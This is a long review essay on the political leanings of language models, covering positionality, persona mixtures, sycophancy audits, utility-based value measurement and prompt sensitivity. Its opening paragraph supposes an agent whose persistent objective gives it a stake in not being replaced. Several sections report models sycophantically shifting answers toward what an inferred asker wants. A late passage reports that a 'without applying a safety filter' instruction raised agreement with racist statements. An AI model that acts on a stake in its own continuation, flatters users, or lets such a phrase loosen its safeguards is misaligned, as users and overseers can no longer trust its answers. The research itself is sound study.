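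Even if models passed, the result might not last. Neuman thinks their apparent impartiality may depend on having no lasting stakes. An agent with persistent memory and a long-term objective could come to resemble an interested party, for example when it advises an organisation on whether to replace it. He stresses that the agent would only need an objective that it can better achieve by continuing to run, not a fear of being switched off.

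### A position built up in layers

*From Bias to Positionality* argues that a model speaks from a particular standpoint, not from nowhere or everywhere. Even if the world's texts covered all of human life, the people who build a model train it on a particular selection they have filtered. The paper therefore argues that "positionality" is a better word than "bias" for what researchers should study.

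Bias is a deviation from a standard. When a bank uses software to approve loans, discrimination law supplies that standard. There is no similar standard for what a chat model should write about the monarchy. Researchers often leave the standard unstated. A review by Sourojit Ghosh and Kyra Wilson found that 82 percent of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of the word. The review also mentions websites that require real names. Asking whether such a policy is biased does not address who decides what a real name is, or whether the site needs one.

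Neuman and colleagues also dislike the word "bias", although they take a different view of where models speak from. They found the word in the title or abstract of eleven of the twelve papers they reviewed on models' left lean, and they object that using it confuses prejudice with a mere difference of principle.

*From Bias to Positionality* describes a model's position as a series of layers, each inheriting material from the one before. At every layer, it distinguishes the creators' position, the behaviour they intend, and the behaviour that results, which it calls "enacted". The table gives examples.

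| Layer | Creators | Intended | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| World of texts | Countless authors, most of them unaware of the model | Whatever each author wanted | Conflicting positions, including fiction and lies |
| Corpus | People who collect and filter text | Filters on C4, a large web collection, to remove harmful content | The filters also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text |
| Fine-tuning | Raters and safety teams | Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Models often fail to follow such principles |
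| System prompt | Product teams and business customers | An identity, values and a style, mostly hidden from users | Framing largely determines answers to the Political Compass |
| Application | Designers and developers | Cues that affect how users read the model | A single confident voice that uses "I" and can seem objective |
| Conversation | The user | The user's purpose or a requested role | Drift, flattery, or behaviour that the company tried to prevent |

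The threefold distinction is useful for a case like Arya, which Gab advertises as conservative but which leaned left in the Washington Post's test. The creators' position and the intended behaviour are conservative, but the enacted behaviour leaned left. *From Bias to Positionality* uses "rupture" for cases in which material from a lower layer breaks through a later one. This may have happened to Arya, though the Post's test can't confirm it. Calling Arya "biased" wouldn't specify whether it was being judged against Gab's promise, American public opinion or equal space for both sides.

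The paper acknowledges that models do not meet some of the conditions for having a position in the full sense, since they have no lived experience and are not accountable speakers. Someone who takes a position normally takes responsibility for it and may face consequences for it. A columnist who supports a war that goes badly has to face her readers, but nobody can hold a language model to account in this way. The paper still applies positionality to models because users treat their output as speech and often believe it more than they should. In its view, accountability belongs to the whole arrangement of people, companies and software, so those who build and deploy the model should be the ones asked to state a position.

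*From Bias to Positionality* uses standpoint theory to ask why people give chat models too much credibility, whereas Collins and others wanted to explain why people gave Black women too little. The paper raises the objection that it applies a concept made by and for marginalised people to corporate machinery. It replies that it uses the concept to criticise that machinery. This seems fair as long as nobody concludes that a model deserves the hearing that standpoint theorists demanded for people.

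The case against the word "bias" is strongest for open-ended writing. The word still works well where there is an obvious standard, for example when a model rejects a motion only because of the party named on it.

The claim that a model speaks from a standpoint is also uninformative unless researchers say which standpoint, since even a railway timetable has one. Identifying the standpoint is difficult because several layers shape what a model says. The paper acknowledges that in a live conversation it can be hard to tell whether a stance came from the model's construction, the user's prompts or the exchange between them.

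### Whether a borrowed position makes an ideology

Mannheim's definition of ideology requires speakers to express the position of a social group they belong to. A model belongs to no social group, but its answers can still depend on other people's social positions. If a company's raters are mostly young graduates and prefer the answers that young graduates usually give, the model will tend to give those answers too. A sociologist could then study the model's output as Mannheim studied political writing and learn something about the raters. Studies have found political differences between models from different companies or countries, which suggests that such influences are real.

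Some of a model's output is ideological in a derivative sense, because it expresses other people's social positions. That doesn't give the model an ideology in Mannheim's sense, in which people's own lives in a group shape how they think. If a recession put young graduates out of work, their politics might change, and their new views would still express their social position. A model that had learned their old views would keep giving the old answers until somebody retrained it.

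It is also unclear whose ideology the output would express. A trade-union newspaper's position also comes from someone else, but we know it comes from the union. A chat model's answer may combine the views of journalists, the preferences of raters, a company's fear of scandal and the opinions of the person asking. In some cases one influence clearly dominates, as when a company writes its political position into the system prompt and the answer expresses it. In most cases, nobody has yet separated these influences.

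## Models as mixtures of simulated speakers

A chat model may answer the same question differently for a conservative and a progressive. One explanation, the persona-mixture view, is that the model's answers don't come from a single speaker. In pretraining, the network learned to continue text by preachers, trade unionists, libertarian bloggers and many others, and the prompt makes some of these speakers more likely than others. On this view, a model's politics is a bit like that of a newspaper's letters page, where we can count the letters on each side but they come from many writers.

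### The network and its characters

The pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators in 2022, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed the idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). Their paper distinguishes the simulator, which is the network and the procedure that picks each next piece of text, from the characters in the text. In their view the simulator has no beliefs or goals, even though a character can seem to have them, since the network that writes a socialist's speech can just as easily write her opponent's reply.

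Shanahan and colleagues compare this with a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start and keeps to it, whereas a model picks no object and only produces answers that fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all the answers, but it may name a different one if the guesser regenerates the reply. The same could happen if a base model continued an interview with a voter who has complained about rents and praised her local church. Many different voters would fit those remarks, and each further answer rules some of them out. If the model continued the interview twice from the same point, the voter might choose a different party each time.

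*The Persona Selection Model*, an Anthropic paper by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), extends the idea of a model as a mixture of simulated speakers from base models to finished assistants, which most audits test. According to the paper, pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, and each post-training dialogue is then evidence about who the assistant is. Personas that would have given the rewarded reply gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation itself can shift it further.

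Some of their evidence comes from narrow training that has surprisingly wide effects. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also claimed that the United States has 38 states, presumably because people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century. Evidence also comes from inside networks, where researchers have found patterns of activity that occur when somebody in the pretraining text is being sycophantic. When they artificially strengthen such a pattern, the assistant becomes sycophantic.

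None of this evidence concerns political positions, but the same reasoning applies to them. If raters reward replies that sound like a liberal professional's, post-training could make the model more likely to simulate liberal professionals in general. The assistant might then pick up their views on immigration even if no post-training example mentions it.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas explain everything an assistant does. They accept that behaviour unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against their view. But when a Claude model called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct in the same reply, they interpreted this as a poor portrayal of a character who is both helpful and wary of trick questions. Their interpretation may be right, but if odd behaviour can always be explained as a poor portrayal, it is hard to know what would refute their view.

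They also think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and values to the assistant character, even if not to the network. On their account, then, a chat model could have an ideology in the way a character in a novel has one.

### A sum over personas

The persona-mixture view has a simple formula:

P(a | c) = Σ P(z | c) × P(a | z, c)

Here a is an answer, c is the whole prompt, and z is a persona. P(z | c) is the weight the prompt gives to that persona, and P(a | z, c) is the probability that the persona would give the answer. We multiply the two for each persona and add up the results. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses an integral instead of a sum because speakers differ by degrees in their emotions, beliefs and goals.

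Suppose there are only two personas, a progressive who gives the left-leaning answer to a policy question 90 percent of the time and a conservative who gives it 20 percent of the time.

| What the prompt reveals about the asker | Progressive weight | Conservative weight | Left-coded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 76% |
| Conservative | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 34% |
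| Progressive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5% |

The conservative cue moves the answers by 42 percentage points and the progressive cue by only 10.5. The progressive persona already has most of the weight at the start, so a progressive cue can add little to it. Neither persona has changed its views or treated anyone differently, so this difference can arise without the model trying harder to please conservatives.

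The default weights alone would produce an asymmetry even if the two cues in the table were equally strong. The conservative cue is stronger, changing the odds on the progressive persona from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the progressive cue changes them by a factor of less than 5. But a progressive cue with a factor of 16 would still raise left-coded answers by only 13 points, to 88.9 percent. If the default weights were equal, cues of that strength would move the answers by 31 points in either direction.

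On this view, the measured lean of 76 percent is an average that matches neither persona's lean. It is still evidence about the network, because post-training may have set the personas' default weights, and those weights affect the answers to anyone who doesn't say who they are.

The formula follows from probability theory, so it holds for any model and anything we choose to call a persona. It becomes a claim about language models only if we also assume that the personas resemble recognisable human speakers and that each keeps roughly the same views when the prompt changes. Evidence for or against the persona-mixture view therefore has to be about these two assumptions.

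### What six models told conservatives and progressives

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel varied the asker while keeping the questions the same. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 1,643 questions from a Pew Research Center typology quiz, Pew's American Trends Panel surveys and the Political Compass. They then put 587 of the questions, including the 500 panel questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, to each model under six conditions. The two stages produced 30,990 responses.

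In the main conditions, the prompt either had no introduction or began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same words with "progressive Democrat". For the panel questions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to compare the model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. This distance measures how far answers would have to move along the ordered options to turn one group's pattern into another's.

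| Asker | Share of the 500 questions on which a model answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model, and brought it below one half for all six models. On the Political Compass, it moved five of them to the right of the midpoint. The sixth, GPT-4o, moved only from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the asker was introduced as a university researcher auditing AI, the answers hardly differed from those with no introduction. Introducing the asker as a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation moved the answers to the right, but less than the conservative Republican introduction did.

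All six models moved further for the conservative than for the progressive. The researchers' permutation test gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six models. We can be fairly confident of the direction for these models, but six models from five companies are a small sample for claims about chat models in general.

The headline ratio of eight to one is much less certain. It compares an average shift in distance of 0.081 towards Republicans with one of 0.010 towards Democrats. Measured by share of questions, the leftward shift was 10 to 17 points, so the ratio is closer to three or four to one. After three more rounds of the same questions, the average change in distance from Democrats under the progressive introduction was zero, which leaves no meaningful ratio. The distance measure probably understates leftward movement, because Democrats' answers are spread over several options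 and a model that gives a single letter can't match that spread, however far left it moves.

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". They used the 30 most partisan questions and got 2,038 usable replies. When the asker was not introduced, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time and the Republicans' 11 percent. They named the Democrats' answer 87 percent of the time when the asker was introduced as a progressive and 19 percent when introduced as a conservative. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, and most gave the multiple-choice format as the reason.

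They conclude that audits partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit an auditor it infers is on the left. They don't claim that the lean is an artefact or that it would disappear under a neutral prompt, which they think is hard to define.

### Does the lean come from the imagined auditor?

The conservative introduction clearly changes the answers, but it is much less certain that the lean without an introduction comes from tailoring answers to suit a left-leaning auditor.

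Törnberg and Schimmel tried three more askers on the 30 most partisan questions: an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, and a retiree with a mailed survey. If models gave left-coded answers mainly because they inferred that the asker was a liberal academic, their answers to the retiree should have been much less left-wing. But the average distance from Democrats' answers rose by only 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, and fell slightly for the student, compared with a rise of 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The models may have predicted that the retiree would want left-coded answers too, but a simpler explanation is that most of the lean doesn't depend on an academic asker.

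The models also described the default asker as a centrist, rating it 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). This is hard to reconcile with their reports that the asker wanted the Democratic answer three-quarters of the time. Those reports may reflect the answers the models would have given anyway, much as people who find an answer obvious often assume that the questioner does too. As the researchers acknowledge, a model's account of its reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer.

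The researchers' remaining argument is that models that leaned further left at the start moved further right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80), which they call the mark of accommodation rather than ideology. With six models, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98. Such a correlation can also arise mechanically, because the change is calculated from the starting score. If the models' scores under the conservative introduction were unrelated to their starting scores and varied just as widely, we would expect a correlation of 0.71. That expected correlation falls to about 0.2 if the starting scores vary much less than the scores under the conservative introduction, as they do in the shares of questions, so the mechanical effect may not explain all of the 0.80.

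Even a genuine correlation would fit several explanations. A model might treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that an ideologically committed model should resist such an instruction rather than move further. However, if every model answers like a conservative when asked, they all end up in roughly the same place, and the ones that started furthest left move the most.

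### One accommodating speaker or many speakers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to want. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that training on human preferences is a likely source, because raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this kind of training can make sycophancy worse, and that instruction-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, increases it on political questions. Such a shift counts as a skill rather than a fault when someone asks for it, and the paper also notes that other researchers study similar behaviour as steerability, testing whether a model can adopt the outlook of a given community.

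A sycophantic model might be a single speaker who has views and adjusts them to the company. We can write this down as easily as the mixture:

P(left-coded answer) = (1 − s) × own + s × wanted

Here "own" is how often the speaker would give the left-coded answer without accommodating the listener, "wanted" is how often the speaker thinks the listener wants that answer, and s is how much the speaker accommodates. We can assume that "own" is 0.80 and s is 0.75, and take the values of "wanted" from the 30-question probe.

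| Asker | Mixture of two personas | One accommodating speaker | Observed in six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 76% | 76% | 70–77% |
| Progressive | 86.5% | 85% | 85–93% |
| Conservative | 34% | 34% | 14–43% |

The numbers in both explanations could be chosen freely, so the match with the data supports neither, and these results can't be used to distinguish them. Both formulas are weighted averages, and they differ only in whether the weights belong to different speakers or to one speaker's opinions and manners.

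In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 chat models comment on short, balanced accounts of events based on 450 policy disputes. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of Pew's nine political types, some included a first-person argument for one side, and some did both. Three language models, two of them among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

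The models that shifted most toward the user after a stated opinion were not always the ones that shifted most after a stated identity. When the user supplied both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the shifts each produced alone. A mixture of simulated speakers would produce this result, because the first conservative cue would already have moved most of the weight to conservative speakers, leaving little for the second to move. A single speaker who accommodates the user would also produce it, because that speaker learns little from a conservative's opinion after hearing that she is a conservative.

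In a more telling test, Fu and colleagues used the system prompt to give five of the models their own political personas. The persona substantially changed a model's starting position but had limited effect on how far the user could then shift it. If the system prompt and the user only reweighted the same set of simulated speakers, a conservative user should have little effect on a model that already had a strongly conservative persona. It seems more likely that models tend to accommodate the user whichever character they play.

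This result doesn't rule out personas, because a persona can be sycophantic. On Marks and colleagues' account, post-training could have selected an assistant character that tends to agree with people. In that case, the model would be simulating one sycophantic character rather than many progressive and conservative ones, and the shift in its political answers would reflect sycophancy more than ideology.

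Control conditions matter here because a model might react to any personal detail. *Poli-Bias* (2026) varied the user's nationality in questions about international conflicts, and therefore included a user with a neutral persona. Only a shift towards the user's country is sycophantic, so the paper separately counted cases where the analysis moved against that country and cases where it changed without favouring either side.

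A more direct test would ask two questions in one conversation and repeat the conversation many times. In the two-persona example, a left-coded first answer raises the weight of the progressive from 0.80 to 0.95, so the second answer is left-coded 86 percent of the time. After a right-coded first answer, the second is left-coded 43 percent of the time. An accommodating speaker whose picture of the listener hasn't changed would give the left-coded second answer 76 percent of the time, whatever the first answer was. The questions should concern issues with no logical connection, such as gun laws and abortion, because even a single speaker may try to keep answers on related issues consistent.

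### Whether post-training leaves a mixture

The repeated answers that Törnberg and Schimmel collected are a problem for the simplest form of the view. They asked the 500 panel questions four times in each main condition, at a setting that lets a model's replies vary. In most cases the model gave the same letter all four times. If each reply came from a speaker drawn afresh with the default weights in the example, all four answers would fall on the same side only about a third of the time. A figure such as 76 percent therefore seems to be the share of questions on which the model nearly always gives the left-coded answer, not the chance that a progressive speaker answers any given question. A defender of the view can let the weights and the personas' answers differ from question to question, but the model then looks less like a set of speakers taking turns.

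Kang and colleagues think that the description of a model as a mixture of simulated speakers fits base models but no longer fits after post-training. They compared seven base models with their chat versions on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and people's exchanges with chatbots. Each model had to continue the conversation as the human speaker. If a model has learned how people write, it should predict real human replies about as well as its own. This was roughly true of the base models. For the chat versions, their own replies were very predictable and human ones much less so, even though the prompt told them to simulate a user.

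In terms of the formula, Kang and colleagues argue that the assistant's personality no longer depends much on the prompt. They also argue that chat models are more sensitive to words they treat as direct or implied instructions, which fits the suspicion that "As a conservative Republican" works partly as an instruction. Marks and colleagues disagree about the formula. They think a distribution over personas survives post-training and that the conversation still conditions it. The comparison of base and chat models tested how well the models imitate people's writing, not the models' politics, so it can't settle whether their political answers still come from a mixture.

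Running the experiment with conservative and progressive askers on base models would help explain why answers shift with the asker's politics. People often discuss politics with those who agree with them, so a base model might well continue a conservative's question with a conservative's reply, even without being trained to please anyone. If the shift were just as large in base models as in their chat versions, pretraining would be enough to explain it. If it were much larger in the chat versions, rewards for agreement would be the likelier cause.

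### Simulated citizens who are too alike

If a language model contains a wide range of speakers, it should be able to produce a varied population on request. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, tested this using data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. Each person had made 20 choices, each between two policy proposals. The researchers gave chat models each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and asked which proposal that person would choose. They tested nine models on the Chilean data, each at three levels of randomness, and three of the nine on the French and Brazilian data.

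The models matched the individuals poorly. In Chile, they agreed with the real person on 51 to 57 percent of the choices, where guessing would give 50 percent. On choices held back for testing, the models reached at most 61 percent. A method that used only the general popularity of each proposal reached 68 percent.

The researchers measured variety by placing real citizens and proposals on a two-dimensional map, where positions predicted who chose what. They made a similar map for the simulated citizens and aligned the two using the proposals. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated citizens' positions was between 0.4 and 10.5 percent of the variance for real citizens. A neural network draws these maps, and its random starting point could have affected the result, so the researchers redrew them 30 times for each of three models in each country. The simulated citizens were less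 varied in all 270 cases.

The simulated citizens were also easier to classify than real ones. A classifier given people's backgrounds and their positions on the map could tell left-wing from right-wing Chileans 67 percent of the time. It succeeded 93 percent of the time with citizens simulated by one Qwen model, yet that model matched the real people's choices only 52 percent of the time. Its simulated citizens acted on the political label in the prompt more consistently than real people act on theirs, and often in the wrong way.

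Small changes to the prompt also altered the choices. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31 percent of them. The original prompts gave the person's left-right position as a number without explaining the scale. When the prompt added that the lowest number meant extreme left and the highest extreme right, the same Qwen model changed 28 percent of its choices for Chile, 22 percent for Brazil and 20.5 percent for France. Its agreement with real people rose by only 3 to 4 points.

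In Chile, without the labels, proposals that appealed more to real left-wingers tended to appeal more to simulated right-wingers (a correlation of −0.44). Adding the labels reversed this pattern, raising the correlation to 0.41, but the simulated Chileans became even more alike, with their variance falling from 6.2 to 1.6 percent of the human figure. The researchers designed this test after seeing the first results and ran it on one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

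The persona-mixture view can explain the effect of the labels, since a clearer description should select a different speaker. The effect of order is harder to explain, because someone who backs a proposal only when it comes first can hardly be said to have a view on it, though order sometimes sways real survey respondents too. We could keep the formula by letting each persona's answers depend on the order, but we would have to give up the assumption that personas keep their views when the prompt changes.

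The lack of variety also has a more ordinary explanation. Age, sex and a number reveal little about a person, and at the lowest level of randomness a model answers a question the same way for everyone with the same description. If 60 percent of left-wing men of 40 prefer a proposal, a model that always picks the most likely answer will show all of them preferring it. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that such thin descriptions may restrict variety, though the higher levels of randomness they tried in Chile did not restore it.

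All their models were also chat models, which Kang and colleagues argue are the wrong ones for simulating people. They recommend either a base model with a long life story in the prompt, or a base model that proposes several replies and a chat model that chooses among them. Repeating the Chilean test on a base model, with a life story for each citizen, would show how much of the missing variety comes from post-training and sparse descriptions. The result could still support the persona-mixture view for base models, but the assistants that people actually audit would remain poor at representing other people's views.

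## Models as holders of stable values

On the persona-mixture view, a model's politics depends on which speaker the prompt elicits. On a rival view, training gives large models values of their own that show up whatever the prompt. Comparing the two views requires the idea of a value disposition, which is a tendency to favour certain outcomes or principles across prompts, tasks and roles. A model could have such a disposition without having an ideology, just as a judge might reliably favour tenants over landlords without having a wider political programme. Nor does a value disposition require inner conviction, since a disposition is only a reliable pattern in what something does under given conditions, such as glass breaking when dropped.

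Researchers can test for a value disposition in four ways:

- **Rewording:** the model makes the same choice when the wording, option order or language changes but the meaning does not.
- **Counter-pressure:** the model keeps to its choice when someone pushes against it without giving a good reason.
- **Transfer:** the values that a questionnaire measures also affect real tasks, such as giving advice or marking essays.
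- **Persistence beneath a role:** some trace of the values remains when the model plays somebody else. An actress who plays a tyrant tells us little about her own values until the script runs out and she has to improvise.

People don't pass these tests perfectly either. Rewording a survey question can change their answers, and they often fail to act on values they profess. A model could likewise have a weak disposition, or one that holds only in some conditions.

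### Consistent choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made one of the boldest cases that language models have values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to the United States introducing a carbon tax. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and asked which one the model would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the options to cancel any preference for one letter.

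They then looked for a set of utilities, or numbers expressing how highly a model ranks each outcome, that would reproduce these choices:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the model chooses x over y. μ (mu) is an outcome's average utility, and σ² (sigma squared) is how much its utility varies between occasions. Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

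Suppose three policies x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose x over y 84 percent of the time, y over z equally often, and x over z 98 percent of the time. Researchers can check such predictions by fitting the utilities to the model's choices on some pairs and using them to predict its choices on others.

Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test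 also made more decisive choices, and the utilities fitted to those choices predicted them better.

The models answered each question separately, so they could not have kept their answers consistent by remembering earlier ones. This makes it hard to dismiss the choices as noise. But coherence doesn't show what the model is ranking. A model that always chose the more admirable-sounding outcome would have perfectly coherent preferences, even if they affected nothing else it did. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a more demanding test of coherence. It strengthens or weakens one property of an outcome in seven steps to check whether a model's preferences follow the property that is supposed to matter.

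Mazeika and colleagues studied political values using 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They also had Llama 3.3 70B play more than 30 politicians and average party members, then mapped these simulated people and the language models according to their utilities. The main dimension separated left from right. The language models clustered closely, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports that they lean left.

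The simulated politicians complicate the claim that a language model has one value system. The utilities that Llama produced as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump. Since one network can produce such different utilities, those fitted to its default answers may describe the assistant persona rather than the network.

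The utilities of larger models were also more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared pretraining data caused this, but most of their experiments used chat models, so similar post-training could explain it equally well.

### When a model can decline to choose

The same method seemed to show that GPT-4o values human lives unequally. According to its fitted utilities, it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the scale without a midpoint, but it chose "No preference" every time when the scale had a neutral midpoint.

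Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely creates such preferences. Defenders of the original method could reply that a forced choice exposes a bias that would otherwise stay hidden, as when an employer says that two applicants are equally good but always hires the man. The employer's choices matter because she has to fill the post. But a chat model can usually answer that lives have equal value, and giving that answer every time is also consistent behavior. The forced ranking is most relevant when the model has to choose, such as when it decides which of two aid projects to fund.

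This experiment concerned the value of lives in different countries, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o would also choose a neutral option for the 150 policies. However, Wachter and colleagues found high rates of avoidance, which suggests that some models often would.

Khan and colleagues also tested five models on 180 survey questions about values. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of a format for a cultural difference.

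Their hiring test measured values less directly, by having the models compare cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Requiring the models to explain their reasoning before giving a rating greatly changed some results, especially for letters that expressed a long-term or short-term outlook. Some preferences also changed when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

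These results seem to contradict the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and after long passages of software code. The utilities were highly correlated across these versions of the questions.

However, the two groups measured different things. If a new format made a model rate every item one step higher, the average rating would shift, but the order of the items and the correlation would stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options. They found that some models always answer A, or always B, when they have no clear preference, and that treating these answers as ties improved the predictions. A change of format may therefore change a model's score in an audit without changing the audit's ranking of policies.

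Researchers have known since at least 2024 that models often answer differently when they can write freely than when they must choose from the quiz's options. Paul Röttger and colleagues reported this that year in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which Khan and colleagues also cite for the finding that small changes in phrasing can move answers by more than the differences between preferences. The obvious next step was to vary the prompt systematically and see what stayed the same.

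### Hundreds of prompts in 14 languages

In September 2026, *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the Political Compass. For each condition, the researchers sampled 300 prompt settings that differed in language, instructions, option order and answer labels. They balanced the order and labels so that a model that always picked the same position or letter would end up in the centre.

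The larger models still leaned towards the left and the libertarian end of the social axis. To see whether a few extreme answers caused this, the researchers counted the economic statements on which a model's most probable answer was left-wing. The smallest Gemma model scored 50 percent, the same as answering at random. The share rose with size to 71 percent in the largest Gemma model and 67 percent in the largest Qwen model. The larger models' lean is therefore fairly broad, though nearly a third of their economic answers were right-wing.

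Changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on an axis that runs from −10 to 10. The ideologies assigned to a model generally kept their relative positions, so a model assigned a libertarian-left ideology stayed on the left in every language. Languages with a lot of training text did not differ in any simple way from those with little. The researchers infer that the models represent political positions in broadly the same way in every language, with some shifts between languages.

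Reducing the randomness of the answers did not make the results more reliable. The models concentrated probability on fewer options, but small changes to the prompt affected their answers more.

The study also compared forced choices with free-text replies in English, which the model itself matched to one of the four options. On average, the free-text scores were 0.65 points further left on economics and 0.72 points closer to the libertarian end, but both differences were within the margin of error. When the Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before replying, the gaps grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. The size of these gaps is uncertain because only 12 prompt settings per model were exactly comparable. Still, free-text replies did not remove the lean in these models.

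The larger models are fairly stable when questions are reworded. Rewording can change their scores and many of their individual answers, but the direction of their lean stays the same.

### From stated preferences to real tasks

A model loses nothing by choosing one outcome over another. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time in free-text replies to questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, but the fire was hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes the same objection to another study, whose supposedly revealed preferences came from hypothetical cases rather than from choices that the model had reason to think were real.

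Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when it could bring about an outcome they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models. These utilities predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy on average and 92 percent for political policies. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models compared the finished texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

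| Difference between the prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no stated cause | 40.5% |

The 95 percent interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the promised outcome made no detectable difference. Urging the models to write better improved their work, so they were capable of more. They also wrote worse texts when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so they did not always disregard the cause. But the researchers chose causes that post-training had probably taught models to oppose, so the worse writing may be a learned response to harmful requests rather than a result of the model's ranking.

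This is good evidence that the fitted utilities are not goals the models work towards. It is weaker evidence against a value disposition, which doesn't have to motivate effort. For example, a translator who favours higher taxes may translate a contract equally well whether or not her client supports them.

A model's values are more likely to appear in its advice than in its task performance. Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed or null. A user who asks which charity to support could therefore get an answer that reflects the model's preferences, even if those preferences don't affect how well it writes an essay.

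The way researchers measure a model's preferences also affects how well those preferences predict its later actions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from the choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. Someone trying to predict how a model will allocate a housing budget would probably learn more from watching it allocate smaller budgets than from asking for its views on housing.

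### Arguments and assigned roles

*Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested how assigned roles and political arguments affected the answers of two small chat models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered 126 political questions under nine combinations of role and argument, each of which could be liberal, conservative or absent. Roles affected the answers more than arguments did. With no role, the answers were most mixed when the prompt included conservative arguments, and in the conservative role, when it included liberal ones. So opposing arguments seem to have changed some answers in both directions, as we would expect if the models had no strong attachment to either side.

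*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested a blunter form of pressure. One prompt variant told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In free-text mode, this raised average agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.32 and with a statement about astrology by 1.20, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The instruction gave the models no reason to accept either claim, and the astrology result suggests that it increased agreement in general rather than moving the models' politics. The researchers selected these examples after seeing the results, so the exact effect sizes may not replicate. But along with the shift that occurs when the asker is a conservative, these examples suggest that models' default positions change easily.

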